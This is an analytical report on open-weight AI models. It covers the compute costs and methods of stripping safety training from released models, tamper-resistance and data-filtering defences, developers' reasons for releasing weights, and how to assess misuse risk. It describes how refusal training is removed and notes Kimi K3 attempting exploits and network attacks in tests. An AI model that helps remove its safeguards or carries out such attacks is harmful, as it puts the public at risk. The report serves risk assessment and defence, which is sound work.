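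Researchers trying to delete knowledge from finished models have run into the same problem. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) conclude from earlier work that a capability is extremely hard to remove once a pre-trained model has it. One explanation, cited by O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) in *Deep Ignorance*, is that fine-tuning usually adds a thin "wrapper" over abilities that stay underneath. A little more training can then bring those abilities back.

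### Published costs since 2023

In 2023 researchers removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 2 70B for less than $200. The Center for AI Policy's *Meta Conducts Limited Safety Testing of Llama 3.1* later cited the figure in criticising Meta for apparently testing only the safety-trained version of a newer model for dangerous abilities.

By July 2024, removing safety training on a single GPU took one minute for Llama 3 8B and 30 minutes for Llama 3 70B, according to *Badllama 3* (2024). At $2 per GPU-hour, the longer run would cost $1.

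The newest figure is for Kimi K2.5, which has about 15 times as many parameters as Llama 2 70B. In a 2026 evaluation by researchers from Constellation, Brown University, Imperial College London and other institutions, one tester cut the model's refusals from 100% to 5% with less than $500 of compute and about ten hours of work, leaving its core capabilities intact. These numbers come from *Kimi K2.5*, an automated summary of the evaluation, so they are less certain than the others.

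Sometimes there is little safety training to remove. When UK AISI / CAISI tested Kimi K3 in July 2026, its safeguards didn't prevent it from trying to develop exploits or attack simulated networks, so the cost of removal for those purposes was effectively zero. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, the testers had to switch off some of the safeguards, which remain on in the public versions.

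### How large the ratio is and whether it grows

*Badllama 3* puts the training of Llama-65B, an early Meta model, at 116 GPU-years, the work of one GPU running for 116 years. Retuning it would take somewhat over 200 GPU-hours, a figure scaled up from a run on a 7-billion-parameter model. A year has 8,766 hours, so

116 × 8,766 ≈ 1.02 million GPU-hours, and 1.02 million ÷ 200 ≈ 5,000.

Retuning the model therefore takes about one five-thousandth, or 0.02%, of the work that went into training it.

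In theory, a larger model doesn't have a larger ratio. The rule of thumb for training compute, six operations per active parameter per token, also applies to fine-tuning. The number of parameters is the same in both cases and cancels out:

ratio = training tokens ÷ fine-tuning tokens.

More training data raises the ratio of training cost to removal cost, as long as removal doesn't also need more examples. Meta trained Llama-65B on 1.4 trillion tokens, and DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion. As a share of training tokens, the same amount of fine-tuning would therefore be about a tenth as large for V3 as for Llama-65B.

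The published figures vary far more than this. *Collaborative Hardware and Software Design in the Era of Large Language Models* (2024) reports that pre-training Llama 2 70B took over 1.72 million GPU-hours, which would cost $3.4 million at $2 per hour. The table estimates K2.5's training cost from DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation. For Llama 3 70B, it uses Meta's totals for the closely related Llama 3.1 models, which imply roughly seven million GPU-hours for the 70B version.

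| Model | Training | Removing safeguards | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-65B | 1.02 million GPU-hours | over 200 GPU-hours | about 5,000 |
| Llama 2 70B | $3.4 million | under $200 | over 17,000 |
| Llama 3 70B | about 7 million GPU-hours | 0.5 GPU-hours | about 14 million |
| Kimi K2.5 | about $10 million | under $500 | over 20,000 |

The first three models are almost the same size, so size can't explain why the ratio for Llama 3 is so much higher. Better methods explain most of the difference. *Badllama 3* reports that removing safety training took hundreds of GPU-hours in 2022, tens in 2023 and minutes in 2024. *Badllama 3* also aimed to make removal as fast as possible, while K2.5's tester only needed it to work.

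The two Llama 3 models suggest that the ratio shrinks with size, since the larger one has about nine times as many parameters but took 30 times as long to alter. Two rounded timings are too little evidence to be sure, but none of these figures shows the ratio growing with size alone. The absolute cost matters more to an attacker, and many individuals can afford $500 whether the developer spent $10 million or $1 billion on training.

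### What removal exposes in larger models

Larger models know more, so removing their refusals exposes more. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, measured this in five Llama 3 models with between 1 billion and 405 billion parameters. They gave each model a multiple-choice test of background knowledge relevant to biological weapons, and separately counted how many openly dangerous requests it complied with. They then multiplied the two scores:

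effective dangerous capability = accuracy × compliance rate.

The original models typically complied with fewer than 5% of the dangerous requests, although the 70-billion-parameter model complied more often. With their safeguards removed, models complied with up to 95%. Removing the safeguards hardly changed accuracy, which rose from about 55% for the smallest model to 85% for the largest. Most of the original models had a combined score (compliance multiplied by accuracy) below 0.05. At 95% compliance, the score would be 0.52 for the smallest model and 0.81 for the largest.

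The "safety gap" is the difference between a model's scores with and without its safeguards. It grew with model size in both the Llama 3 family and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, whose models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters.

The combined score probably understates how much the danger grows with size. Each question has four options, so a model that knows nothing would get 25% by guessing. O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on the same test. The smallest model's 55% may therefore reflect very little knowledge. But the questions cover harmless background facts, so even a high score doesn't show that a model could help someone make a weapon.

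Testing a model with its safeguards in place can also hide the added danger of a larger model. The larger Llama 3 models knew more than the small ones but mostly also refused dangerous requests more reliably, so they looked no more dangerous. A developer who wants to know what a release will make possible has to test the model without its safeguards.

*Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) identifies only one frontier open-weight model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, whose developer reported trying to fine-tune it for harm before release. OpenAI concluded that the altered model wasn't substantially more dangerous than models already available. *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel) notes that DeepSeek and Alibaba released similarly capable models within weeks, without presenting comparable tests.

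### What the published prices leave out

The price of compute excludes the attacker's time and skill. The person who tested K2.5 needed about ten hours and presumably had relevant experience. The figures for Llama 3 cover only the final runs and leave out the research that made them so short. People who download an altered copy need none of that time, skill or research, and Özcan and colleagues report that hundreds of versions of gpt-oss without safeguards have appeared since its release.

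Removing safety training can also make a model worse. Of the two methods Dombrowski and colleagues tried, one lowered the quality of answers to harmless questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models, and the other hardly changed it. The loss didn't show up in scores on the multiple-choice test, so whether an altered model appears to have kept its abilities depends on what the testers measured.

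By contrast, CTC Sentinel (2026), a journal published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point, describes removing safety training from frontier-scale models as uncertain and says it often degrades performance. The K2.5 result suggests that a skilled tester can avoid most of the damage. Both could be true if amateurs made many of the altered copies online.

Very large models also need more hardware. Dombrowski and colleagues had eight H100 GPUs, which could handle models of up to about 300 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter. They could alter Llama 3.1 405B only in a compressed form and with only one of their two approaches. K3 has about seven times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 405B.

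Fully fine-tuning Llama 3.1 405B takes about eight bytes of memory per parameter. At that rate, K3 would need 22 terabytes, enough to fill about 160 H200 GPUs. This is a rough upper limit, and methods that change fewer parameters need much less memory. Renting 160 GPUs at $3 per GPU-hour would cost about $480 an hour, or $4,800 for ten hours. A hobbyist with a gaming computer might not be able to do the job, but a small organisation that can rent the machines could.

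### Tamper-resistant training

Tamper resistance is the degree to which a safeguard survives changes to the weights. Some researchers try to increase it by simulating attacks on the safeguards during training and adjusting the model so that it still refuses afterwards. Others train a model so that harmful fine-tuning also damages its general abilities, which would leave the attacker with a model of little use.

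Defences against fine-tuning have performed poorly. Their developers often report that they withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples. But according to Casper and colleagues, when other researchers tested them, the best lasted only several hundred steps, or small updates to the weights. Defences that last longer tend to reduce the model's general knowledge and fluency.

In *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses Are Susceptible to Simple Attacks*, Kuo, Smith and Yadav (2026) found that simple attacks raised the rate of harmful answers from below 10% to between 16% and 96% in models protected by two prominent defences. The largest model had 8 billion parameters, but nothing suggests that the defences would work better in larger ones.

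Making a defence against fine-tuning ten times stronger could still add little to an attacker's costs, because even thousands of fine-tuning steps may take only minutes and cost tens of dollars, as Casper and colleagues point out. They expect that someone with enough data and fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards, so the practical aim is to make this sufficiently onerous. Özcan and colleagues think it's far too early to dismiss such defences and want developers to invest more in them. Developers have made little use of them so far, and the Future of Life Institute's *Protecting Safeguards from Fine tuning* (2025) reports that OpenAI released gpt-oss without any such defences.

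### Filtering dangerous material out of the training data

A model can't reveal information it never learned, even if someone removes its refusals. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 550 billion tokens each. The models were identical except for their training data. One was trained on the full dataset, and the others were trained after the team had removed material related to biological threats from the data.

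The filter had two stages. A program first searched every document for words from a list of suspicious terms. More than 90% of the documents contained fewer than two of these terms and passed without further checks. A small language model then classified each remaining document as either about dangerous biology or only mentioning something like a pathogen in passing. Because the second stage processed so few documents, the filtering used less than 1% of the compute needed to train the main model.

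The team also tried a stricter filter that skipped the second stage and removed every document the word list had flagged. These made up 8.4% of the pre-training documents, and many were harmless. The filtered models still did about as well as the unfiltered one on tests unrelated to biological threats.

To measure dangerous knowledge, O'Brien and colleagues used the same test as Dombrowski and colleagues, but removed the questions that models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options together, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it.

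The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge. The models substantially resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 305 million tokens of relevant biology, more than ten times as much as the best defences added after pre-training could withstand. Fine-tuning on unrelated text, which can accidentally weaken other safeguards, didn't restore the knowledge.

This is less impressive in dollar terms. Each attack took about 17 hours on two H200 GPUs, or around $100 at $3 per GPU-hour. O'Brien and colleagues accept that an attacker who can manage 100 steps can probably manage thousands more. They think the harder part may be finding good training material. Creating the test and its accompanying collection of biology documents cost over $200,000, and dangerous material should be harder to assemble than this fairly harmless substitute. If that is right, filtering could raise an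 attacker's costs from hundreds of dollars to tens of thousands, and the attacker would also need expertise in biology. Nobody has yet measured how much material an attacker would need.

When given a passage containing the answer, the filtered models could use it about as well as the unfiltered model. Another defence, which disrupts a model's processing of harmful topics, prevented this, but it failed when the attacker also fine-tuned the model. No combination of defences in the study withstood both attacks.

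How much this matters depends on what the model adds to the documents. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person who can find the right paper could just read it. But a model with search tools might find and combine papers that a novice wouldn't understand. Human experts search their own fields better than outsiders do, so a model that lacks the background knowledge may also search less well. Casper and colleagues know of no direct test of this in large models.

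O'Brien and colleagues also tried adding false information about biological threats to the training data, hoping to make the knowledge even harder to restore. This didn't work better than filtering alone, and it often improved the filtered models' scores on the test. The team suspects the false documents still made the models familiar enough with biology to guess better.

### Whether filtering works in larger models

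O'Brien and colleagues' model took about 2.3 × 10²² FLOP to train by the usual rule of thumb, less than half a percent of Epoch AI's estimate for Kimi K2.5. The team stopped when the unfiltered model could answer half the questions on the original test. They didn't turn the models into chatbots or agents, so the experiment can't show how filtering would affect a model that plans experiments or uses laboratory software.

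Rathi and Radford provide some evidence about scale from models they trained with between 61 million and 1.8 billion parameters. They tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping knowledge of biology. Medicine stood in for dangerous knowledge because models this small are too weak to show dangerous abilities.

Their filter worked on individual tokens instead of whole documents. A model can learn from a few useful sentences in a document about something else. OpenAI's early model GPT-2, for example, learned basic French from short quotations in English documents. Token filtering hides such passages from the model and keeps the rest of the document.

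Token filtering had a greater effect on larger models. The largest filtered model was about as good at predicting medical text as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the compute. Filtering whole documents was less effective, leaving the model about as good as an unfiltered one trained with one thirtieth of the compute. The token-filtered model scored around chance on medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. It could still learn to refuse medical questions, which addresses the concern that a model must understand a topic before it can refuse to discuss it.

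This is encouraging for larger models, but K3 has more than 1,500 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Results at the frontier have also been mixed. Casper and colleagues cite one study that found gpt-oss's filtering ineffective and another in which filtering failed to remove knowledge of niche scientific topics. Developers usually publish too little about their filters for outsiders to know why some work and others don't.

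Filtering training data is cheap, but a developer may not discover a mistake until the end of pre-training, and might then have to pay to train the model again. A careful test also needs a second model for comparison. Anthropic tested the filtering of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear material by training pairs of models from scratch, one on filtered data and one on unfiltered data. Training a second model just for comparison would be hard to justify near the frontier, so a developer would probably test the filter on small models and trust that it still works on the large one.

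### Why biology is easier to filter than hacking

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering training data works for precise knowledge that a model gets from a small part of that data. Much dangerous biology is like this. For example, a model can't work out from general principles which mutations appeared in a particular virus experiment. If the papers that report them are filtered out, the model won't know them, and few users will notice.

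Filtering training data works less well at preventing general tendencies, such as insulting people or complying with harmful requests. These don't depend on particular facts, and a model can pick them up from almost any large collection of human writing. In some studies, models trained on data without toxic text were less resistant to certain attacks than models trained on unfiltered data.

Hacking is closer to a general skill, because finding a flaw in a program requires understanding how the program works, which a model also needs to write and repair software. A report that helps a defender fix a flaw also shows an attacker where it is. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can separate offensive hacking from defensive security. A developer that removed everything useful to an attacker would probably make its model worse at programming, which is one of the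 main uses of these models.

Reinforcement learning could restore a model's ability to write exploits much more easily than a skill that needs a laboratory to verify, because a program can check whether an exploit works. A model can also try an exploit, read the error message and try again. Filtering training data therefore protects more in biology, where it removes facts, than in coding, where a capable model can rebuild much of what it lost.

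### Chinese releases with reduced cyber abilities

Several Chinese developers nevertheless cut the hacking abilities of their newest models in late 2026. Ding and Anderson reported for Bloomberg in November that Tencent reduced the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before releasing it that month. Moonshot AI did something similar with Kimi K3.1 Pro, and Alibaba's latest Qwen model also has weaker offensive abilities. The developers say they improved the models' defensive abilities at the same time.

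The cuts came after China's Ministry of Commerce proposed in October to ban exports of AI tools that can attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also gave a safety reason, saying that models' cyber abilities, and soon their biological ones, would reach a level "where it's actually possible to do harm".

Whether the reductions last will depend on how the developers made them. If they kept the relevant material out of pre-training, an attacker would have to teach the model those skills. If they trained a finished model to perform badly or refuse, the model probably still has the skills, and removing that training might cost no more than it did for K2.5. K3.1 Pro's name suggests that Moonshot AI built it on K3, whose pre-training was already complete. In that case, the company must have made at least some of the reduction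 after pre-training, which is usually the weaker method.

Ding and Anderson do not report how far the models' abilities fell or how hard they would be to restore. An outside team could find out by comparing the models' scores on hacking tests before and after fine-tuning. A large recovery after a small amount of training would mean that the developers had hidden the abilities rather than removed them.

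Even a complete removal would apply only to new models. People who downloaded K3 still have a model that completed AISI's simulated network attack once in ten attempts, and they have no reason to switch to a weaker model for such attacks. The reduction can still hold back later improvements, but only if other developers make similar cuts, because otherwise an attacker can wait for a model from a company that doesn't.

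Xiaojian Li, founder of the safety company Fangcun AI, told Ding and Anderson that removing offensive material from training was "a good balance between cost and effectiveness" but not perfect. Z.ai took a different precaution before releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 in August, carrying out security reviews and warning organisations about flaws in their systems. Once an organisation has repaired a flaw, changing the model's weights cannot make the flaw exploitable again.

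## Why developers release weights and why they stop

Every open-weight model near the frontier exists because an organisation paid to train it and then published its weights. Few organisations do this, and two of the largest, Meta and Alibaba, have changed their approach to releasing weights more than once since 2025. Developers mostly publish weights when doing so loses them few sales and helps another part of their business, so they may stop if either condition changes.

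### What a developer gains

Companies that don't depend on selling access to models lose the least revenue by releasing weights. Meta earns most of its money from advertising. *Open Sourcing GPTs* (Habibi, 2025) cites comments by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, who expected little near-term revenue from Llama but wanted to build generative AI into all of Meta's products. OpenAI and Anthropic sell access to their models, so releasing the weights would give away their main product.

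A free model also limits what rivals can charge. Time reported that Llama had put Meta's competitors under financial pressure. Alderson's *Open weights are quietly closing up* compares open-weight models to generic drugs, which force drug companies to cut the prices of older treatments and earn their profits from new ones. Kimi K3's output costs less than a third as much as Claude Fable 5's, so customers who can accept a somewhat weaker model have good reason to switch.

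Meta also had a defensive motive. In a 2024 essay quoted in TechRadar's *Mark Zuckerberg claims open-source is 'necessary for a positive AI future'*, Zuckerberg said he wanted to avoid depending on a competitor's closed system "where they can restrict what we build".

Outside developers who adopt a model also produce tools, fine-tuned versions and research that its maker can use. Habibi found that language-model researchers became significantly more active after Meta released the first Llama. In *Competing for the Future of AI*, Jamison and Yu (2026) tried to value these benefits using 95 open models from Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI. They estimated that the immediate gains from openness covered less than half its cost, and concluded that companies release models mainly to improve later ones and attract more users to them.

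That conclusion depends on strong assumptions. Jamison and Yu inferred the costs from the companies' choices, not from their accounts, so their method would count a release made out of conviction as one made for future profit. They also assumed at first that each adopter was worth 2.5 units of immediate revenue, then estimated a value of 0.03, and couldn't reconcile the two steps. Their evidence that openness attracts adopters is stronger than their division of the gains into short-term and long-term.

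Alibaba benefits more directly, because it also sells cloud computing. Its chief executive, Eddie Wu, argues that developers who run small Qwen models on their own machines also need the cloud for larger jobs (Jordamøn, 2026, *The open-source runway*). By January 2026 people had downloaded Qwen models more than a billion times from Hugging Face, and Alibaba Cloud's revenue from AI products had grown at triple-digit rates for nine quarters in a row. Demand for AI was rising everywhere, so it's hard to tell how much of that growth came from Qwen.

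Chip makers have a similar interest. Artzi, in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, points out that Nvidia would gain if many organisations trained and ran models and none was strong enough to develop its own chips. In July 2026 a coalition of model developers, cloud companies and open-source organisations signed a letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, which argued that open weights increase competition and protect customers from dependence on a single provider. Nvidia published the letter, and Microsoft (2026) also hosts a copy.

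For start-ups, a release is also advertising. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that the attention DeepSeek received in 2025 showed other Chinese start-ups how a release could help them attract investment and talent. These start-ups also have too few chips to serve all their users while training new models. Moonshot AI, for example, couldn't serve everyone who wanted K3. A company in that position loses less by letting others host its model.

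The Chinese government has reasons to approve of open-weight releases. Webster suggests that people who build on Chinese models may think better of China and buy more from its cloud companies, while cheap models put pressure on American developers' prices. China's president, Xi Jinping, encouraged "open source and openness" in a July 2026 speech, but he also called for security and control. Webster believes the government could stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so officials must have considered the risks of K3 acceptable.

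Some executives may release weights because they believe in openness. Zuckerberg has argued for it since at least 2024, and now presents it as an alternative to concentrated power. His beliefs have often matched Meta's interests, so it is hard to know which mattered more. But CB Insights quotes him saying that Meta would continue only "as long as it's helping us".

### Why better models are harder to give away

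Habibi compared major models' benchmark scores with whether their developers released the weights. Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to release a model's weights when it scored 10 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the best existing open model. A developer with a big lead can charge for access, while one with a small lead has less to sell and may gain more from outside contributions.

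Jamison and Yu found a related pattern among users. They measured openness with an index covering weights, licence, data and three other features, and estimated its effect on adoption as

effect of openness = 6.45 − 14.92 × model quality.

Quality runs from 0 to 1. For the median model, at 0.17, the effect of openness is about +3.9, meaning it attracts users. The effect falls to zero at 0.43 and reaches −2.1 for the best model in the data, at 0.575. Jamison and Yu suggest that strong models need so much hardware that many users have to run them in the cloud. If so, open weights are worth less to those users.

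These results make it sound as though developers will close steadily as their models improve. Xu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *The Economics of AI Foundation Models*, show why that needn't happen. In their mathematical model, a developer sells to a company that builds an application and might later switch to a rival. Publishing more information and tools makes the developer's model easier to adapt, but some of that material also makes switching easier. The best choice depends on how much the customer learns that is useful only with the original model:

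- If the customer learns little, the developer can't keep it for long, so it opens fully and charges a high fee in the meantime.
- If the customer learns more, the developer restricts openness to discourage it from leaving.
- If the customer learns a great deal, the developer can lower its fee and open up again, because the customer has a strong reason to stay.

This is a theory, and customers may be less attached than it implies. Cursor built two products on Kimi K2.5 but chose to train its next model from scratch.

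### How Meta and Alibaba changed course

| Date | Developer | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2023 | Meta | Llama | published |
| September 2025 | Alibaba | Qwen3-Max | withheld |
| April 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark | withheld |
| August 2026 | Meta | Muse Glimmer | published |
| August 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen3.8-Max | promised for the following week |
| 12 October 2026 | Meta | Wonder and Wonder Full | withheld |
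| 15 October 2026 | Meta | Muse Spark Open | published |
| 16 November 2026 | Alibaba | Qwen4-Max | withheld |

Business Standard attributes Meta's move away from open models to the poor reception of Llama 4 in 2025. Caution may also have played a part, since Zuckerberg published a letter that July discussing the risks of superintelligence, according to Fortune (2025). Muse Spark, the first model from Meta's expensive new research group, was available only through the company's own products and services.

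By August 2026 Zuckerberg was promising to release "some open source models soon" (Fox Business, *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands*). Nolan (2026) suggests in *Meta embraces open-source AI models again* that Meta wanted to regain momentum after its recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's. Meta gave away relatively little with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model distilled from the larger Muse Spark, which was still closed.

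Meta also promised to publish Muse Spark 1.2, then its most advanced model. Muse Spark Open appears to be the promised version and was one of the best open-weight models available, but Meta had already replaced it with its closed Wonder models, which it kept to sell. Khaleej Times' *Meta unveils new 'open' AI model to rival Chinese competition* (2026) notes that Meta had announced the Wonder models three days earlier and claimed that they rivalled the most advanced versions of ChatGPT and Claude.

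Alibaba has published Qwen weights under a permissive licence since 2023. After withholding Qwen3-Max, it launched three more closed models within three days in spring 2026 and said it would keep publishing models in "developer-friendly sizes". Jordamøn connects this with Alibaba's goal of $100 billion in annual cloud revenue within five years. Its cloud revenue was $4.15 billion in the last quarter of 2025, so it would have to grow about sixfold.

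Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 in July 2026, and Alibaba responded within days by previewing Qwen 3.8 and promising its weights. The Decoder's *Alibaba's Qwen takes on Kimi K3 with open-weight Qwen 3.8* describes this as partly an attempt to disrupt K3's momentum, because Moonshot AI was still selling access to K3 and hadn't yet published the weights. The full Qwen3.8-Max has 2.4 trillion parameters. It was the first Max-class model whose weights Alibaba promised to publish, according to The Decoder's *Alibaba’s open-weight Qwen3.8-Max*.

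Three months later Alibaba again withheld the weights of its flagship model, Qwen4-Max. The Straits Times' *Alibaba unveils new flagship AI model in riposte to US rivals* reports the company's claim that the model beat Claude Fable 5.1 and Kimi K3.1 Pro on coding tests, and its promise of smaller open versions. Ding and Anderson's report mentions both the closure and China's draft export controls, but gives no explanation from Alibaba. The company had withheld earlier Max models long before China proposed those controls, so it already had commercial reasons for keeping weights closed.

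### Start-ups and OpenAI

DeepSeek's release of R1 in January 2025 led other Chinese companies to publish weights. Epoch AI notes that Baidu dropped its commitment to closed models when it released ERNIE 4.5, and cited DeepSeek as a reason.

Moonshot AI needs revenue from its models more than Meta does. Its annual recurring revenue reached $300 million in June 2026, and The Decoder reported in July that it planned to go public in as little as six months. This may explain why it sold access to K3 before publishing the weights and set conditions for large hosts. Z.ai also delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights, but for safety work. Xiaomi has published models too. It mainly sells phones and other devices and, like Meta, doesn't depend on selling access to its models.

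OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 but kept its flagship models closed, and Google has long done much the same. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* predicts that the most successful open models will be small ones that complement closed agents. A customer could use the small models for routine work and pay for a stronger model when needed. This gives closed developers a reason to keep publishing small models, but not their best ones.

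### Published models and future releases

Developers cannot recall models they have already published. Xu and colleagues cite an August 2026 Hugging Face count of more than 150,000 published derivatives of Qwen models. People can keep using these derivatives and the models they are based on, whatever Alibaba decides about Qwen4-Max. But new releases will continue only as long as somebody is willing to pay for training and publish the result.

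AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means* argues that the supply of open models no longer depends on any one company. When Meta launched Muse Spark without releasing its weights in April 2026, five other major developers already had strong positions, and the supply continued. This is good evidence that open-weight releases can continue after one developer stops making them.

However, several developers are more likely to stop releasing weights at once than the number of companies suggests. Most developers of large open-weight models are Chinese, so the Chinese government could stop them all together. Developers also react to one another. Baidu opened its models after DeepSeek did, and Alibaba promised the Qwen 3.8 weights just after Moonshot AI's K3 appeared. If Moonshot closed its models, Alibaba would have one less reason to release its own.

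### If every developer stopped today

If no developer released the weights of another model after November 2026, people who had K3, GLM-5.3 or Muse Spark Open could still run, fine-tune and share it. Commercial hosts could keep offering these models under the existing licences. The models would perform as well as before, but their backward-looking lag behind the best closed models would grow by one month every month.

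The table starts from a lag of four to seven months and a gap of 8 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). It assumes that closed models keep improving at the pace between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, about 8 points in eight and a half months. For the length of cyber tasks, it uses AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months:

task length relative to the frontier = 2^(−lag ÷ 4.7).

| Months after the last release | Lag (months) | ECI gap (points) | Cyber task length relative to the frontier |
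|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4–7 | 8 | 36–55% |
| 6 | 10–13 | 14 | 15–23% |
| 12 | 16–19 | 19 | 6–9% |
| 24 | 28–31 | 31 | 1–2% |

After two years, the gap would be almost as large as the 32-point gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5.5. This projection extends past trends, and two years is a long time to extrapolate. The gap could grow faster if closed developers use their own models to speed up research, as Epoch AI expects they increasingly will.

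Further training would slow the decline. Cursor improved Kimi K2.5 considerably within months, but this took tens of millions of dollars' worth of compute. People could also fine-tune the old models on the outputs of newer closed ones, at least while closed developers sold access. Letting a model use more tokens would help too, but users of closed models can do the same.

The growing lag matters more for some uses than others. A law firm that has K3 summarise documents would still get summaries as good as today's, and might eventually run it on cheaper hardware. An old model would become less useful for attacking computer networks as defenders used newer ones to find and repair flaws. But if a model can already help with a dangerous task that has no such defence, it would remain just as useful for that task after closed models improved.

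The case is extreme because it assumes that universities stop releasing weights too. If only companies stopped, a team like the one behind K2-Horizon could still train new models. At DeepSeek-V3's cost per operation, pre-training that team's largest model would cost about $3.4 million, which a government or foundation could pay. Such teams could keep adding new open-weight models, but these would probably be well behind what the companies could have released.

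### Whether rising costs will end releases

A company has already paid to train a model when it decides whether to release its weights, so the decision depends on the sales it would lose, which don't necessarily rise with the cost of training. Training costs matter more when the company plans its next model, because investors want to know how they'll get their money back.

Moonshot AI's finances illustrate the difficulty. The higher of the two illustrative figures for K3's final training run was about $42 million. If that run took the same share of research compute spending as final runs did at MiniMax or Z.ai, Moonshot AI's total research compute spending would be about $190 million to $340 million. That is roughly 60% to 115% of its annual recurring revenue in June, before the cost of staff and of serving customers. Another host can charge less for the same model because it has not paid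 for that research. Alderson notes that these developers "are not charities" and that several had already tightened their licences or begun launching models through their own services.

Yet developers have kept releasing weights as costs have risen. Moonshot AI published the weights and design of K3, which is much larger than DeepSeek-V3. K3 seems to contradict CB Insights' prediction that only technology giants like Meta and Nvidia could afford competitive open models. Epoch AI found that the gap in training compute between open models and the frontier had grown, though not dramatically, while the lag in capability stayed roughly constant.

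Alibaba's reversals are also hard to explain by cost alone. It promised the weights of its 2.4-trillion-parameter model after almost a year of withholding its best models, and nothing suggests that training had become cheaper. Competition from Moonshot AI is a better explanation. Larger models may even be less commercially risky to release, because few customers can run them on their own hardware and many will still pay for hosting. The developer can collect part of that money if hosts obey its licence.

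High costs could still reduce the number of developers. In Habibi's theoretical model, small companies have little reason to train a new model when a good open one already exists, while a larger company can benefit from a new one across many products. The supply of open models would then depend more on companies like Meta and Alibaba, which have other businesses to support but have also changed their minds quickly about releasing weights.

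Developers facing rising costs seem more likely to delay releasing weights than to stop completely. A company can sell its best model, then release its weights once it has a replacement. Muse Spark 1.2 was on sale by 10 August, and what appears to be its open version followed on 15 October, so Meta had at least nine weeks of exclusive sales.

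## How much released weights have added to the risk of misuse

Any harm that published weights make possible will continue whatever their developers release next. Open-weight models have clearly made it easier to produce fake sexual images of real people. They have probably helped hackers too, although a closed service with weak safeguards might have served some of them equally well. There is much less evidence that open-weight models have added to the risk from biological weapons.

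### Marginal risk

The marginal risk of a release is the harm it adds beyond what people could already do with existing models and tools. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, argue that debates about open weights should centre on this quantity. A model that describes a dangerous pathogen adds little if the same description is on Wikipedia. They propose six steps for assessing a particular kind of misuse:

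1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Find out how much of this harm already occurs without open-weight models.
3. Find out what already protects people against it, such as spam filters or criminal law.
4. Look for evidence that open-weight models add to the harm despite those protections.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond, perhaps with AI of their own.
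6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

Kapoor and colleagues applied these steps to fake sexual images made without the subject's consent. People had long made such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to produce more than 100,000 of them. Open-weight image models made the problem considerably worse. Users could fine-tune one to depict a particular person and share the fine-tuned model with people who had no technical skill. Many of these models run on a phone or laptop, so nobody can realistically keep them out of circulation, whereas the developer of a closed model can block requests for such images.

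Kapoor and colleagues' second example was the automated search for software flaws. Attackers already had free tools for this, and defenders could use the same tools. The researchers knew of no case in which criminals had succeeded with an open-weight model. They judged the marginal risk low, assuming that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them. Open-weight models have become far better at hacking since that assessment in February 2024.

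Kapoor and colleagues also reviewed seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had skipped or only partly completed some of the steps. Those six may still be right about the danger, but they don't show that open weights increased it. On biological weapons, they cite two studies from 2024 in which access to a language model gave people no significant advantage over the internet in finding relevant information. The models in those two studies were much weaker than today's.

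The six steps cover only known harms and don't weigh them against benefits, such as finding security flaws. Z.ai claims that its GLM models have found more than 2,400 such flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

### How small increases add up

The size of the marginal risk depends on what a release is compared with. If each developer compares its new model with the last open-weight release, every increase may look small even when the total is large. Suppose a rule allows any release that raises the number of successful attacks by less than 15%, and each new model raises it by 10%. Every model passes. After ten releases, the number of attacks has grown by a factor of

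1.1¹⁰ ≈ 2.6.

Comparing every model with a fixed starting point, such as the models available in 2023, would show the increase in risk. But the harm attributed to the newest model would then include harm that earlier releases would have caused anyway.

A developer deciding whether to publish a model needs to know how much risk it would add to that from models already available. If DeepSeek and Alibaba have published equally capable models, attackers gain little when OpenAI publishes another. DeepSeek and Alibaba can make the same argument about OpenAI's models, and all three may be right. A government considering a rule for every developer therefore needs to know how much risk all the releases add in total.

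### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI tried to measure the marginal risk of gpt-oss before releasing it in August 2025. Its researchers fine-tuned the model to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. For biology, they used reinforcement learning on tasks related to creating biological threats and let the model browse the web. For hacking, they trained it on capture-the-flag exercises, in which the model has to break into practice systems. They then compared the fine-tuned model with OpenAI's closed model o3 and with other developers' open-weight models.

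The altered gpt-oss performed worse than o3, which OpenAI had placed below its "High" risk level in both fields. It may have been slightly more capable in biology than other open-weight models, but OpenAI didn't consider the difference a substantial advance.

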